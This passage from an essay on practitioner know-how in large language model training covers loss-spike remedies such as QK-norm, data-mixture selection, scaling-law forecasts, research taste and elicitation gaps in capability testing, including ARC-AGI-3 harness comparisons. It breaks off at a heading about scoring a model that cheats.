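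To test this suspicion, the engineers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without tensor parallelism, and the version with it had a higher loss. Both chips had used the same random seed, so the initial values in the two halves of the model were correlated when they should have been independent. The team fixed the bug within a day of noticing the poor scores by adding each chip's number to the seed. They then restarted training from scratch, because continuing would probably have produced a model no better than SmolLM2 at almost twice the cost.

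The 3-billion-parameter ablations had also used tensor parallelism, and Hugging Face says their results "made sense". An ablation compares two runs, so its results can look reasonable even if both runs contain the same bug. To detect the bug, the team needed a comparison with a model trained without it.

### Marin 32B and QK-norm

Stanford's Marin team started training a 32-billion-parameter model in June 2025. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) says that one researcher kept the run going all summer while mostly working on other projects.

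The loss in Marin's 32-billion-parameter training run spiked more often than it had with the team's 8-billion-parameter model, but it recovered quickly each time. After the head of the project published the loss curve, many people offered advice. According to the team's informal account, *Marin 32B Spike Fixing*, some thought the run was already doomed, others hedged, and some whom the team trusted said privately that it was probably fine.

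They added some precautions anyway. Between about 70,000 and 80,000 steps the spikes got worse, and then came one from which the loss did not return to its old level. This spike was tiny compared with some of the harmless ones. The team's *Marin 32B Retrospective* describes what they tried:

| Step | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56,400 | Tighten gradient clipping from 1.0 to 0.2 | Spikes continued |
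| 72,200 | Cap unusually large parameter updates | Spikes continued, perhaps less severe |
| Before 80,000 | Skip unusually large updates altogether | Spikes continued |
| 80,000 | Rebuild the optimizer's record of past updates | Stable for a few thousand steps, then more spikes |
| 80,000 | Switch to Muon, a newer optimizer | Looked good at first, then the loss climbed |
| 80,000 | Add QK-norm to attention | Spikes disappeared |

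Not all of the experiments were well controlled. For example, the team accidentally switched off the cap on large updates from about step 74,000 to step 80,000, which may have contributed to the worst of the instability.

QK-norm rescales the query and the key before the model multiplies them. In its simplest form, it divides each entry of *q* by the root mean square of all the entries:

*q̂* = *q* / √((*q*₁² + … + *q*_d²) / *d*)

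It does the same to *k*, and the score becomes

*s* = *q̂*·*k̂* / √*d*

However large *q* was, *q̂* has length √*d*, and so does *k̂*. The dot product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths, which here is *d*. The score is the dot product divided by √*d*, so it cannot exceed √*d*. Each of Marin's attention heads, the units that compute attention in parallel, uses vectors of 128 numbers, which gives a limit of √128, or about 11.3. *Methods of improving LLM training stability* (2024) describes a version with the same limit that uses layer normalisation, which also subtracts the average of the entries. The limit stops scores from growing indefinitely but still lets the model focus sharply, because a token with a score of 11.3 outweighs one with a score of −11.3 by more than six billion to one.

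Many versions then multiply each entry by a learned number called a gain, and the limit of √*d* holds only while the gains stay at 1.

The team resumed training from the step 80,000 weights, added QK-norm and warmed the learning rate up over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped once and then recovered within a few hundred steps, which was about 10 billion tokens according to the Marin retrospective, or 6.5 billion according to the informal account.

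The team already knew about QK-norm. Other groups, including Google DeepMind, had reported that it helped prevent spikes in large models, but Marin's 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial had been stable without it. In the informal account, the team admit they had thought QK-norm was a good idea but not necessary. They may have been right in principle, since Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without it, perhaps by tuning the other settings better.

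### Which kinds of knowledge the teams lacked

Most of these episodes fit mismatched salience, one of Collins's five kinds of knowledge, in which people overlook a detail that matters. Marin's engineers had read about QK-norm but gave it too little weight. Their rule for skipping large updates came from a tip by Luca Soldaini and was modelled on code from OLMo, another open model. In the OPT run, one sign was a collapsing scaling factor, which anyone could have read off a screen once they knew to look for it.

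Hugging Face's experience with its dataloader is close to an example of unrecognised knowledge. The SmolLM2 software included a dataloader that kept long runs fast, and the team replaced it without realising that it did so. The rewinding procedure used in training PaLM is a looser fit, because Google's engineers knew that it worked and lacked only a full explanation of why.

Reading a loss curve is the best candidate for ostensive knowledge. Someone at Hugging Face saw that the loss was noisy in a familiar way and knew where to look. Bekman and Foreman say this intuition comes from studying many curves, and they teach it with a gallery of examples, which is about as close to pointing as a document can get. They also warn that "understanding" in their title mostly means recognising patterns, because practitioners often do not know why a spike happened.

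Concealment is harder to find in teams that publish so much. It would be an example if OpenAI's engineers had similar trouble with GPT-3 and left it out of their paper. OPT's engineers had to work out their own repairs. There is no clear case of uncognizable knowledge.

The tensor-parallelism bug does not fit any of the five categories, which describe knowledge that one person has and another lacks. Nobody knew about the bug until the team discovered it. A visiting frontier engineer might have found it sooner, but could not have warned the team in advance.

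In all of these runs, once the team found a fix, they could state it in a sentence, a formula or a line of code. This counts against the strong form of the third premise, though the bias in the records weakens this evidence. If OPT's engineers sometimes chose a good restart point for reasons they could not explain, the paper would describe only the rule they could explain.

### What has become routine

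Much of this know-how has since spread by the routes Collins described. QK-norm is now a standard part of Qwen3's design, so a team that copies the design gets the protection without needing to understand it. Chen and colleagues call QK-norm the recommended defence against growing attention scores and used it in all their experiments.

The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, took a different approach in 2025 with QK-clip, which intervenes only when attention scores pass a set threshold. It then scales down the weights that produce the queries and keys, whereas QK-norm rescales the queries and keys themselves at every step (*Controlling changes to attention logits*, 2025).

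Setting the learning rate has also become more systematic. With a method called μP, engineers tune the learning rate on a narrow model and carry it over to a wider one. Wortsman and colleagues confirmed that the best learning rate stayed nearly the same as their models grew, but found that μP did not remove the need for QK-norm at high learning rates. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives a simpler rule for six models of very different sizes. The team set the learning rate *η* roughly in proportion to

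1 / √*N*

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token. On this rule, a model with four times as many active parameters gets half the learning rate.

Researchers have also begun to explain why some established practices work. PaLM's engineers introduced z-loss, a small penalty that keeps a model's output scores from drifting far from zero, and many teams adopted it. The drift is a problem because computers round numbers. In bf16, for example, scores of 200.1 and 200.4 both become 200, which erases the difference between the two tokens' scores. In exact arithmetic the drift would be harmless, because it adds the same amount to the score of every possible next token and so leaves the probabilities unchanged.

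Chen and colleagues argue that this rounding causes what they call time-bomb spikes, in which a run looks stable for most of its length and then deteriorates permanently. Lowering the precision of the final layer made the failure come sooner, and raising it to 32 bits kept the runs stable for as long as the researchers trained them. Z-loss and the other remedies they examined all kept the rounding error small. These university researchers used models of at most 1.4 billion parameters, so they learned something about large-run failures without doing a large run. However, they had to provoke the failures with unusually high learning rates, and some causes of failure in larger models may not appear at this size.

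Anyone who wants to learn from other people's runs can read their logs. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists public logbooks from six projects between 2021 and 2023, including BLOOM, OPT and the Chinese-English model GLM-130B, and calls such logbooks one of the best sources on instability. *K2-Horizon* came with logs from 58 training runs and 380 intermediate checkpoints. Practitioners also teach the subject. Foreman's lecture of about an hour and a half, part of a training programme in August 2026, was for people who know supercomputers but may never have trained a language model.

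Foreman also thinks that automatic recovery and regular testing carry over from one site to another, but that optimizer stability at low precision has to be worked out again for each configuration. His team had trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 7.77 trillion tokens. When they tried 80 billion parameters, three optimizers failed within 14 steps, and the one whose range of learning rates had looked safest failed first. He reports that a longer warm-up with gradient clipping fixed the problem, but his team had to find this fix themselves even though they had followed all the earlier advice.

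Standard methods can also fail in a new setting. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), which describes a model for tables of data, first used QK-norm with learned gains, but removed the gains because they kept growing while the loss looked almost flat. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose attention scores grew because it normalised all the heads together, which let a few of them dominate under the Muon optimizer. Normalising each head separately solved the problem. Wortsman and colleagues had already found in 2023 that separate normalisation worked better, but they reported it as one item in a list of additional experiments, which is another example of mismatched salience.

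### Deciding whether a spike matters

Software can easily detect a spike in the loss. The K2 Team count a spike when the gap between the current loss and its recent median exceeds five times the usual fluctuation. Deciding how to respond is harder, and the simplest guide is how long the spike lasts. *Every FLOP Counts* distinguishes narrow spikes, which pass in a few steps and do little damage, from wide ones, which can reduce a model's test results almost to the level of guessing. *K2-V2* (2025), on an earlier model from the K2 Team, reports that engineers rolled back only for wide, malignant spikes.

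The height of a loss spike can be misleading. The spike that ruined Marin's run was small, but the loss then settled at a worse level. Checking where the loss settles is a clear test, but it takes time because training has to continue for a while first. Near step 190,000, the team saw another lasting jump in training loss, but the loss on held-out text did not change, so they suspected the order of the data rather than the model. They repeated that stage with a better shuffling method and cleaner mathematical data, and the jump did not come back.

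Before the bad spike, the people who advised Marin had all seen the same curve and still disagreed. Differences in experience may explain some of the disagreement, but nobody recorded who had trained what. The disagreement is still a problem for the idea that outsiders should defer to people who have done the work. Outsiders have some reason to trust practitioners who agree because they have all learned to see the same thing. But if practitioners disagree, a regulator who hears from only one developer may mistake that developer's opinion for the knowledge of the whole field.

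### Larger runs and reinforcement learning

The largest K2-Horizon model has 375 billion parameters but uses only about 23.6 billion of them for each token. Its main run took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations by the rule of thumb for compute, ten times as many as SmolLM3's and about a fifth of the European Union's threshold. It is therefore a better, though still imperfect, guide to frontier practice than SmolLM3.

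The engineers rolled this model back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times, by as many as 4,217 steps. Size alone does not explain the instability. The K2 Team trained models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same batches of data in the same order, and had to roll back the smaller one 43 times and the larger one only 13.

Most of the routine work was automatic. Every half hour, a monitor checked the recent losses and restarted the run if the loss was too high for ten steps in a row and much too high on at least one of them. The thresholds applied only to that run's range of losses, so someone had to reset them if the range shifted.

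Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run restarted from step 199,500 and soon spiked again. After several more failures, a deeper rollback to step 196,000 let training pass that point without a spike. But the problem returned a little later, and the run restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got it through. The engineers could have programmed the monitor to stop repeating the same restart, but deliberately didn't. An engineer can tell from repeated failures at one step that the checkpoint is suspect, and then has to decide how far back to go, a decision for which *K2-Horizon* gives no formula.

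Practitioners treat unusually large gradients as a warning sign, and Marin's engineers had noticed that they often came before a loss spike. When the K2 Team tested this statistically, they found a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike, when the large gradients might already be part of it. An experienced engineer may therefore see a real pattern but overestimate how much warning it gives, and an outsider with the logs can check this.

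Reinforcement learning has its own form of instability, called entropy collapse, in which a model settles on a narrow range of responses and stops trying alternatives it could learn from. The K2 Team ran into this when they applied their mathematics recipe to the smallest model in the family, which has 0.9 billion parameters. They overcame it by alternating between mathematics and coding. Their recipes varied most across model sizes in post-training, because they adjusted each one to what the model could already do. The published learning-rate rule covers pre-training, so another team could not have learned from it to alternate the two subjects.

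## Choosing training data and trusting small experiments

A poor data mixture is harder to notice than a loss spike because the loss still falls smoothly. The team ends up with a weaker model than it could have had, often without finding out, because it cannot afford a second run for comparison. Hugging Face calls data curation by far the most influential part of training and says the best teams are more obsessed with good data than with anything else. If practitioners know things that documents cannot convey, some of that knowledge is probably about choosing data.

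Suppose a team has ten sources of text and sets their shares in steps of 5%. It has 20 steps to hand out, and the number of ways to divide them among ten sources is

29! / (20! × 9!) = 10,015,005

Testing every mixture with Hugging Face's standard ablation would take about 2.9 billion processor-hours, more than 10,000 times as many as the main run of SmolLM3 took. Real teams have even more options. Marin, for example, lists 23 sources for the last stage of training its 32-billion-parameter model.

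Intuition is a limited guide to choosing training data. Hugging Face reports that papers from arXiv, the online archive of scientific preprints, don't produce better models in practice and can even make a small model worse, although they seem ideal for teaching science and mathematics. Its explanation is that the papers are highly specialised and written in a narrow academic style, whereas models learn best from varied general text. The harm mainly affects smaller models, so a team that gets poor results from these papers on a small model learns little about whether a model 100 times the size would benefit.

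### How a team settles on a mixture

Teams usually start from a data mixture that has already worked. For its 32-billion-parameter model, the Marin team reused the mixture from its 8-billion-parameter one. About 97% of the text came from Nemotron-CC, a collection of web text that NVIDIA had filtered and sorted by quality. Medium-quality text had the largest share, 31%, and high-quality text written by people had only 8%. The team trained until it had gone through the collection once, so these shares probably reflect how much text of each grade existed rather than how useful the team thought each grade was.

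Filtering requires judgement too. To build its FineWeb-Edu dataset, Hugging Face used a language model to score web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a classifier that needed less compute on those scores, and kept pages that scored at least 3. Its researchers had to decide to score educational value and where to set the cut-off, since a stricter cut-off gives cleaner text but less of it.

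Good text is limited, so teams train on it more than once. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes over the same data were nearly as useful as fresh text, but the benefit faded after that. For the last stage of training, Marin's engineers weighted most of their better sources by size, but they counted FLAN, a collection of tasks phrased as instructions, ten times and one set of mathematical texts twice. They had simply carried these multipliers over from the smaller model.

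In that last stage, called a cooldown, engineers lower the learning rate and shift the data towards higher-quality text, according to the Google Open Source Blog. Marin's cooldown took up the last 32,000 of 192,000 steps, and its data was 70% the old mixture and 30% better sources, such as scientific papers and mathematics. A cooldown starts from a saved checkpoint, so a team can try more than one, which it could hardly do with a whole run.

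Marin's team did try two, because the first produced a strange result. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison. The team found that its mathematical data had included the test's questions. Such a leak normally raises the score, but the leaked questions were in a different format from the standard test, and the model had been fitted so closely to that format that it did badly on the standard one. For the second cooldown, the team added Python code and fixed the shuffling and the mathematical data. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7% to 69.1%, and the score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 29.3% to 42.7%. Because the team made several changes together, we can't tell how much the mixture contributed. The team also found the leak only because it lowered the score. If the formats had matched, they might have taken a higher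 score as evidence of a good mixture.

In their ablations, engineers at Hugging Face never change anything without testing that it helps, either by improving the model or by bringing some other benefit with acceptable drawbacks. They test one change against a baseline, adopt it if it works, and test the next change against the new baseline. This keeps the number of experiments manageable, but they warn in their guide that components often interact in nonlinear ways. A change that fails on its own might have helped in combination with another, which a team testing one change at a time would miss.

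Ablations take a lot of compute even for a small model. Outside the main run of SmolLM3, Hugging Face used 69,120 processor-hours on pre-training ablations, 46,080 on ablations for a later stage of training, and 46,080 on the restart and debugging. The ablations alone took about 42% as many hours as the main run. If a frontier developer spent the same proportion on top of a $1 billion run, its experiments would cost about $400 million. It would have good reason to keep the results secret, even though they could be written down in a table and so are not tacit knowledge.

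### Fitting a formula to the mixture

Several groups have tried to calculate a good mixture instead of guessing one. In 2024 Jiasheng Ye and colleagues proposed data mixing laws, which predict a model's loss on one kind of text from the shares of all the sources in its training data. For a model of fixed size and a run of fixed length, the formula is

*L* = *c* + *k* × exp(*t*₁*r*₁ + *t*₂*r*₂ + … + *t*ₙ*r*ₙ)

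where *r*₁ to *r*ₙ are the shares, which add up to 1, and *c*, *k* and the *t*s are constants that researchers fit to the results of actual runs. Suppose *t* is −2 for code and 0 for web text. Moving 10% of the mixture from web text to code then multiplies the second part of the loss by *e*^−0.2, or about 0.82. Each kind of test text needs its own set of constants.

Because fitting the formula to large runs would defeat its purpose, Ye and colleagues trained small models on various mixtures and used ordinary scaling laws to estimate how each mixture would perform in a larger model and a longer run. They fitted the formula to those estimates, then used it to choose a mixture for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. The model performed as well as the default mixture would have with 48% more training steps. This is a big saving, but the default mixture may be a weak baseline,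 and any error in the scaling laws carries over into the formula.

RegMix, which Qian Liu and colleagues published the same year, avoids the extrapolation. They trained 512 models of 1 million parameters each on different mixtures of 1 billion tokens. They fitted a regression to predict performance from the mixture and used it to find the mixture that should do best. The method assumes that mixtures rank in the same order whatever the size of the model. To check this, they trained 64 models of 1 billion parameters on different mixtures, and the one trained on RegMix's choice did best. By the rule of thumb for compute, the 512 small runs together used about 2% as much as one of the larger runs. In the regression, general web text predicted good test results better than Wikipedia did, contrary to a common intuition.

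The Allen Institute for AI used a similar procedure for OLMo 3, a fully open family of models released in November 2025. Its researchers trained many 30-million-parameter models on different mixtures, fitted a separate regression for each test task, and looked for the mixture with the best predicted average across the tasks. When they added or revised a source, they kept the proportions of the existing mixture fixed and treated it as a single source, so they did not have to repeat the whole search.

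They also limited how often any source could repeat, although a small run would not have shown the need for this. Suppose a source has 10 billion tokens and makes up 5% of the mixture. A run of 3 billion tokens uses 150 million of them and never repeats one. A run of 6 trillion tokens needs 300 billion, or 30 passes over the source.

With these methods, a team no longer has to guess the proportions, but people still choose the candidate sources, the limit on repeats and the tests that define a good model. If those tests are all English exam questions, the regression doesn't account for how well the model handles French. OLMo 3's published report lists these choices, so anyone can read and criticise them. Closed developers make the same kind of choices and could list them just as easily.

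DataDecide provides the most direct evidence on how often small runs pick the right data. Ian Magnusson and colleagues built this suite of models, hosted on Hugging Face, from 25 collections of training text, 14 model sizes and 3 random seeds. Using the results of 150-million-parameter models, they could identify the better of two collections for a 1-billion-parameter model about 80% of the time. Extrapolating from several model sizes did no better for the same compute. Since 25 collections make 300 pairs, about 60 pairs came out in the wrong order. Most were presumably close calls, where a wrong choice makes little difference. But a competent team has usually discarded the bad options already, so its remaining choices are close calls.

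### When small runs predict a large one

Small experiments have a better record of forecasting how a single recipe will perform at a larger scale. The Marin team, whose full-time engineers now work for the non-profit Open Athena, publishes such forecasts before training starts and shows the runs live. One early forecast was for Delphi, a series of models of different sizes trained with one recipe. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one of the smaller models, reports that the forecast for the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters, was within 0.2% of its final loss. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the training run.

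In 2026 the team tried this with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The model had 129 billion parameters, with 16 billion active at a time, and trained on 1 trillion tokens. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the forecast loss as 2.252. The final loss was within 1% of that, according to *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026). The site that republished Liang's post says the loss was lower than forecast, which would put it between about 2.23 and 2.25. Liang and Hall founded the project and are hardly neutral, but they published the forecast before they could know the result.

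A 1% error in a loss forecast is significant because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. In the scaling laws of Hoffmann and colleagues, no amount of training can remove about 1.7 of the loss, and the rest shrinks roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. On those figures, reducing a loss of 2.252 by 1% takes about 30% more compute, and reducing it by 0.2% takes about 5% more. This is only a rough guide, because Marin's data and model differ from Hoffmann's. Still, a forecast accurate to 1% can miss a worthwhile improvement.

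Marin's forecast for its largest model, with 535 billion parameters, is a weaker test. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a predicted score on Paloma, a standard benchmark, based on runs 300 times smaller. It calls the prediction a lower bound on performance, because the team meant to keep improving the model during the run. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, says that pre-training finished on 5 November 2026 and describes changes to the data mixture during the run. If a team can beat its forecast by changing the recipe, we can't tell from a good result whether the scaling law was accurate or pessimistic.

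Marin's Snowball model also came within 1% of its target. It trained on more code than the 129-billion-parameter model did, so Dial warns against comparing the two models' losses directly.

Most people care less about loss than about what a model can do, which is harder to forecast. On many tests, small models score close to chance even as they improve. On a question with four options, for example, a model might raise the probability of the right answer from 5% to 30% but still prefer a wrong answer at 40%, so its score doesn't change. Marin finds that scores stay near chance below about 10²¹ operations, even while the probabilities improve smoothly. The team therefore first predicts the probabilities from compute, then converts them into scores with an S-shaped curve fitted to outside models.

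Researchers at Apple disagree that the first step is necessary. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predict accuracy directly from compute with a simple power law:

−ln(accuracy) = *A* / *C*^*α*

where *A* and *α* are constants that researchers fit for each test. If *α* were 0.2, ten times the compute would raise an accuracy of 50% to about 65%. Krajewski and colleagues report that this extrapolates better than the two-step method. Their law holds for a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, though, and developers often train a model for much longer than the usual ratio so that it will be cheaper to run.

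An accurate average can hide large differences between kinds of text. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models and tracked how performance gaps between kinds of text changed with compute. As compute grew, the gaps between academic subjects narrowed, while the gaps between regional varieties of English moved in different directions. A developer could therefore forecast the overall loss almost perfectly and still misjudge how well a model would do on the subject a regulator asked about.

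Results from small experiments have also failed to carry over in ways that no scaling law would have caught. Before Marin's 32-billion-parameter run became unstable, trials of a smaller and a larger model had both gone smoothly, and Marin recalls that their test losses were ahead of schedule. Model size alone therefore cannot explain the instability. The length of the run may have mattered more, because the worst instability came late.

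Before the 535-billion-parameter run, Dial worried most about problems nobody had thought to test for. In the month before launch, he tried to use the hardware as much as possible and looked through many plots by hand. This turned up a numerical fault that affected about one step in 10,000 on about one run in ten, so most short experiments would have missed it. Another problem was in how the optimizer treated token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. The design looked fine at the planned learning rate, where the largest gradient was about six times the typical one, but at a learning rate only 1.2 times as high, the largest was about 60 times the typical one. A third problem appeared only when the engineers left out z-loss and trained a model for unusually long.

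Dial could describe all three problems exactly, and the team recorded them in its public issue tracker. Instructions for finding the next problem are harder to write. "Look at a lot of plots" is good advice, but it helps only someone who can recognise an odd plot.

### Research taste

AI researchers often call skill at choosing which experiments to run "research taste". Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published exercises for developing it. In one, a novice lists research ideas and a mentor rates them, which is close to how Collins's physicists learned from each other. Hugging Face similarly advises people training models to learn what is worth testing as well as how to run a test, because a perfect experiment on an irrelevant choice wastes as much compute as a sloppy one on an important choice. It suggests skipping a test if the change would help neither the intended use nor the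 training process. This is sensible, but a reader without experience may not know whether a change would help.

Dial describes one such decision. His team had 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and had to finish by December. Every week, they asked whether another week spent making the software faster would give them a better model by the deadline than launching the run immediately. They also preferred designs close to those of their two previous runs, because a new design would have to be good enough to justify giving up the evidence that the old one was stable. An outsider can follow all of this reasoning but would struggle to estimate how much faster the software could get in a week, and the decision depended on that estimate.

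Some developers emphasize the process more than the person. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on a trillion-parameter model, attributes progress to a "hill-climbing machine", a system for making one improvement after another. It includes a framework for basing pre-training decisions on scaling. Once a company turns its choices into a procedure like this, new employees can learn them from the procedure, and outsiders could too if the company published it.

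Very few people seem to have tried to measure research taste. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues came close in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). They took pairs of ideas from published AI papers and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, 25 human experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. A language model that the researchers had fine-tuned on earlier results, and that could look up papers, was right 64.4% of the time.

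This counts against the idea that experience gives researchers a general instinct for what will work, but it isn't a fair test of frontier engineers. The experts were judging strangers' ideas, and both ideas in each pair had been good enough to appear in a paper. An engineer choosing next week's ablation knows the code, the data and last week's results. She may choose well because she has this extra information. If so, an outsider with access to the same records could do the same.

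A large supply of chips can produce the same record of successes as good taste, so a team's successes are not good evidence of taste either. Suppose one idea in 20 works. A team that can run 100 ablations has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one that works, and a team that can run ten has a chance of about 40%. The first team will appear to have better taste even if both choose ideas at random.

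A better test would be to give frontier engineers and academics the same documents and ask them to predict the results of the same ablations before anyone ran them. If the engineers did better, they would know something the documents had not conveyed. Open projects such as Marin could arrange this fairly easily, since they already announce their plans in public. So far, Marin's published loss forecasts have come from fitted curves, so they test the scaling laws rather than the engineers' judgement.

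## Getting a trained model to show what it can do

Once a developer has trained a model, someone has to find out what it can do, and regulators usually care more about this than about how the developer chose the data. Testers cannot observe an ability directly. They see a score, and the score depends partly on how well they did the work of elicitation. The elicitation gap measures how far a test fell short:

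elicitation gap = *S*₁ − *S*₀

where *S*₁ is the score under the best known method and *S*₀ the score under the evaluator's own. If a model solves 60% of a set of tasks with the best known method and 25% with the evaluator's, the gap is 35 percentage points. Somebody may find a better method next month, so any gap measured today is a minimum.

METR (2024), a research organisation that tests frontier models, wrote elicitation guidelines that aim to measure what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work. METR reasons that someone may steal or publish the model and modify it, and that users of a popular product will try many approaches an evaluator never thought of.

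### What an evaluator can change

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that small changes in formatting could change the accuracy of some open models by as much as 76 percentage points, according to Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates models. That figure is dated, but formatting still mattered in late 2025. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) compared nine ways of writing a grid of coloured squares as text and found that a poor choice reduced performance by roughly 10%.

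Evaluators can also give the model more attempts. If it has a probability *p* of solving a task on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 10% chance of being correct, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one correct answer. The extra attempts help only if somebody can recognise the right answer. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but many puzzles have no such check. Land's system produced at least one correct answer for 86% of the public puzzles he tried, but submitted a correct answer for only 77%.

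Tools let a model act on its reasoning or check it. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists a command line, a Python interpreter and internet access among its examples. A model with a command line can test a program before submitting it, which can turn a narrow failure into a success.

The harness connects all this and controls how much the model remembers of its earlier work. METR supplies simple harnesses for evaluators to start from, but expects developers to have significantly better ones.

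A token budget limits how much text a model can process and write. METR gives the example of a model that checks every step so thoroughly that it runs out of tokens before finishing. Another model submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget left. A bigger budget would help the first model, but the second needs a harness that reports how much budget remains.

Finally, an evaluator can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. METR asks for at least enough fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions and use its tools properly. Developers have their clearest advantage here, because outsiders can usually vary the prompt, the number of attempts, the tools and the harness without help, but can change a closed model's parameters only as far as its developer allows.

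### A weak model or a weak test

A model may score zero on a program-repair task because it can't do the repair. It may also score zero because the harness cut off the end of the instructions, because the model acted as if it had no access to the files when it did, or because somebody set the token limit too low. METR lists failures much like these, and they all produce the same score.

Most mistakes made when testing a model lower its score, just as most mistakes in the Glasgow physicists' work with sapphire lowered the result, so a low score needs more explanation than a high one. Leaked test questions are an exception, because they usually raise the score.

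Evaluators can often find out what went wrong in a run by reading its transcript. UK AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from its own tests and found refusals and faults in tool use, as well as failures that seemed to reflect limits in the models' abilities.

METR calls a failure "spurious" if it has little to do with ability and a small fix would remove it on almost any task. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. METR calls the cases in between "tradeoffs", where a fix that helps on one task may hurt performance on another. For example, a model that gives up too early can be told to persist, but it may then waste its budget on hopeless approaches.

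METR thinks that an attentive person who can follow complex instructions should be able to spot a model's spurious bad habits without special knowledge of the task. If so, much of the work of recognising a weak test takes patience more than experience of training models. METR also suggests some checks that need only the scores. A model's success rate should fall fairly smoothly as tasks get harder, so failures on easy tasks point to poor elicitation. An evaluator should also be suspicious if scores vary widely across repeated runs of the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten.

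### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of simple games that come without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens, and the score takes account of how many actions the player needs compared with people. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

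| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The elicitation gap between the best scores in each column is 37.2 points. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 for the whole set of games compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with the maximum. In the Standard harness, low effort did worse than none, so a tester would be wrong to assume that more reasoning always helps.

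The harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. In the Standard harness, Astra chose what to write in visible notes, which carried over from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter also preserved the model's private reasoning between moves, in a form that ARC Prize could not read. When the conversation grew long, the adapter used compaction, which replaces the conversation so far with a shorter version so the model can continue.

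OpenAI had described the problem about five weeks before Astra's release in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8% on the benchmark, which puzzled staff who knew it had finished a Pokémon game. They looked through its attempts and saw that the harness discarded its private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output text.

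OpenAI's staff were better placed to find this problem because they knew that they trained their models to keep earlier reasoning in the conversation. But they did not see it at once, and they started looking after reading ARC Prize's analysis of an earlier model's poor play. OpenAI adds that it had been surprised before by a low public score caused by a harness that dropped reasoning. This looks like what Collins calls mismatched salience. OpenAI's product teams took for granted a setting that was missing from other people's tests, and for a while neither side noticed how much it mattered.

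ARC Prize still uses the Standard score for like-for-like comparisons. Every developer's model gets the same minimal interface, so a difference in scores should come from the models. If each developer designed its own harness, the scores would also reflect the quality of the harnesses. ARC Prize also believes a truly general AI should manage with the Standard harness, since that harness provides all the information needed to solve each game.

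ARC Prize has another reason for keeping task-specific harnesses off its main leaderboard, according to The Decoder. It wants to measure the intelligence of the model, not that of the people who built a system around it. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game with a harness researchers had built for it by hand, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. This objection applies less to the Provider Adapter, whose memory features are the general ones OpenAI uses in its products.

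Some news coverage, including TNW's by its own admission, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase. A regulator who wants to know how much models have improved should compare those two scores. To estimate what customers could do with Astra, the regulator would do better to start from the 99.9%, because customers can turn on the same features.

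The Provider Adapter is also an example of know-how that has already been made transferable. OpenAI advises programmers to use its newer interface, retain reasoning and enable compaction. A tester can follow that advice without understanding why it works, much as a laboratory could buy a TEA laser that it had failed to build. ARC Prize publishes its testing code and reports the two harnesses separately, so other testers can copy both. But testers still depend on the developer. If a developer kept a useful feature out of the public interface, testers would see a disappointing score without knowing why.

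### Scoring a model that cheats

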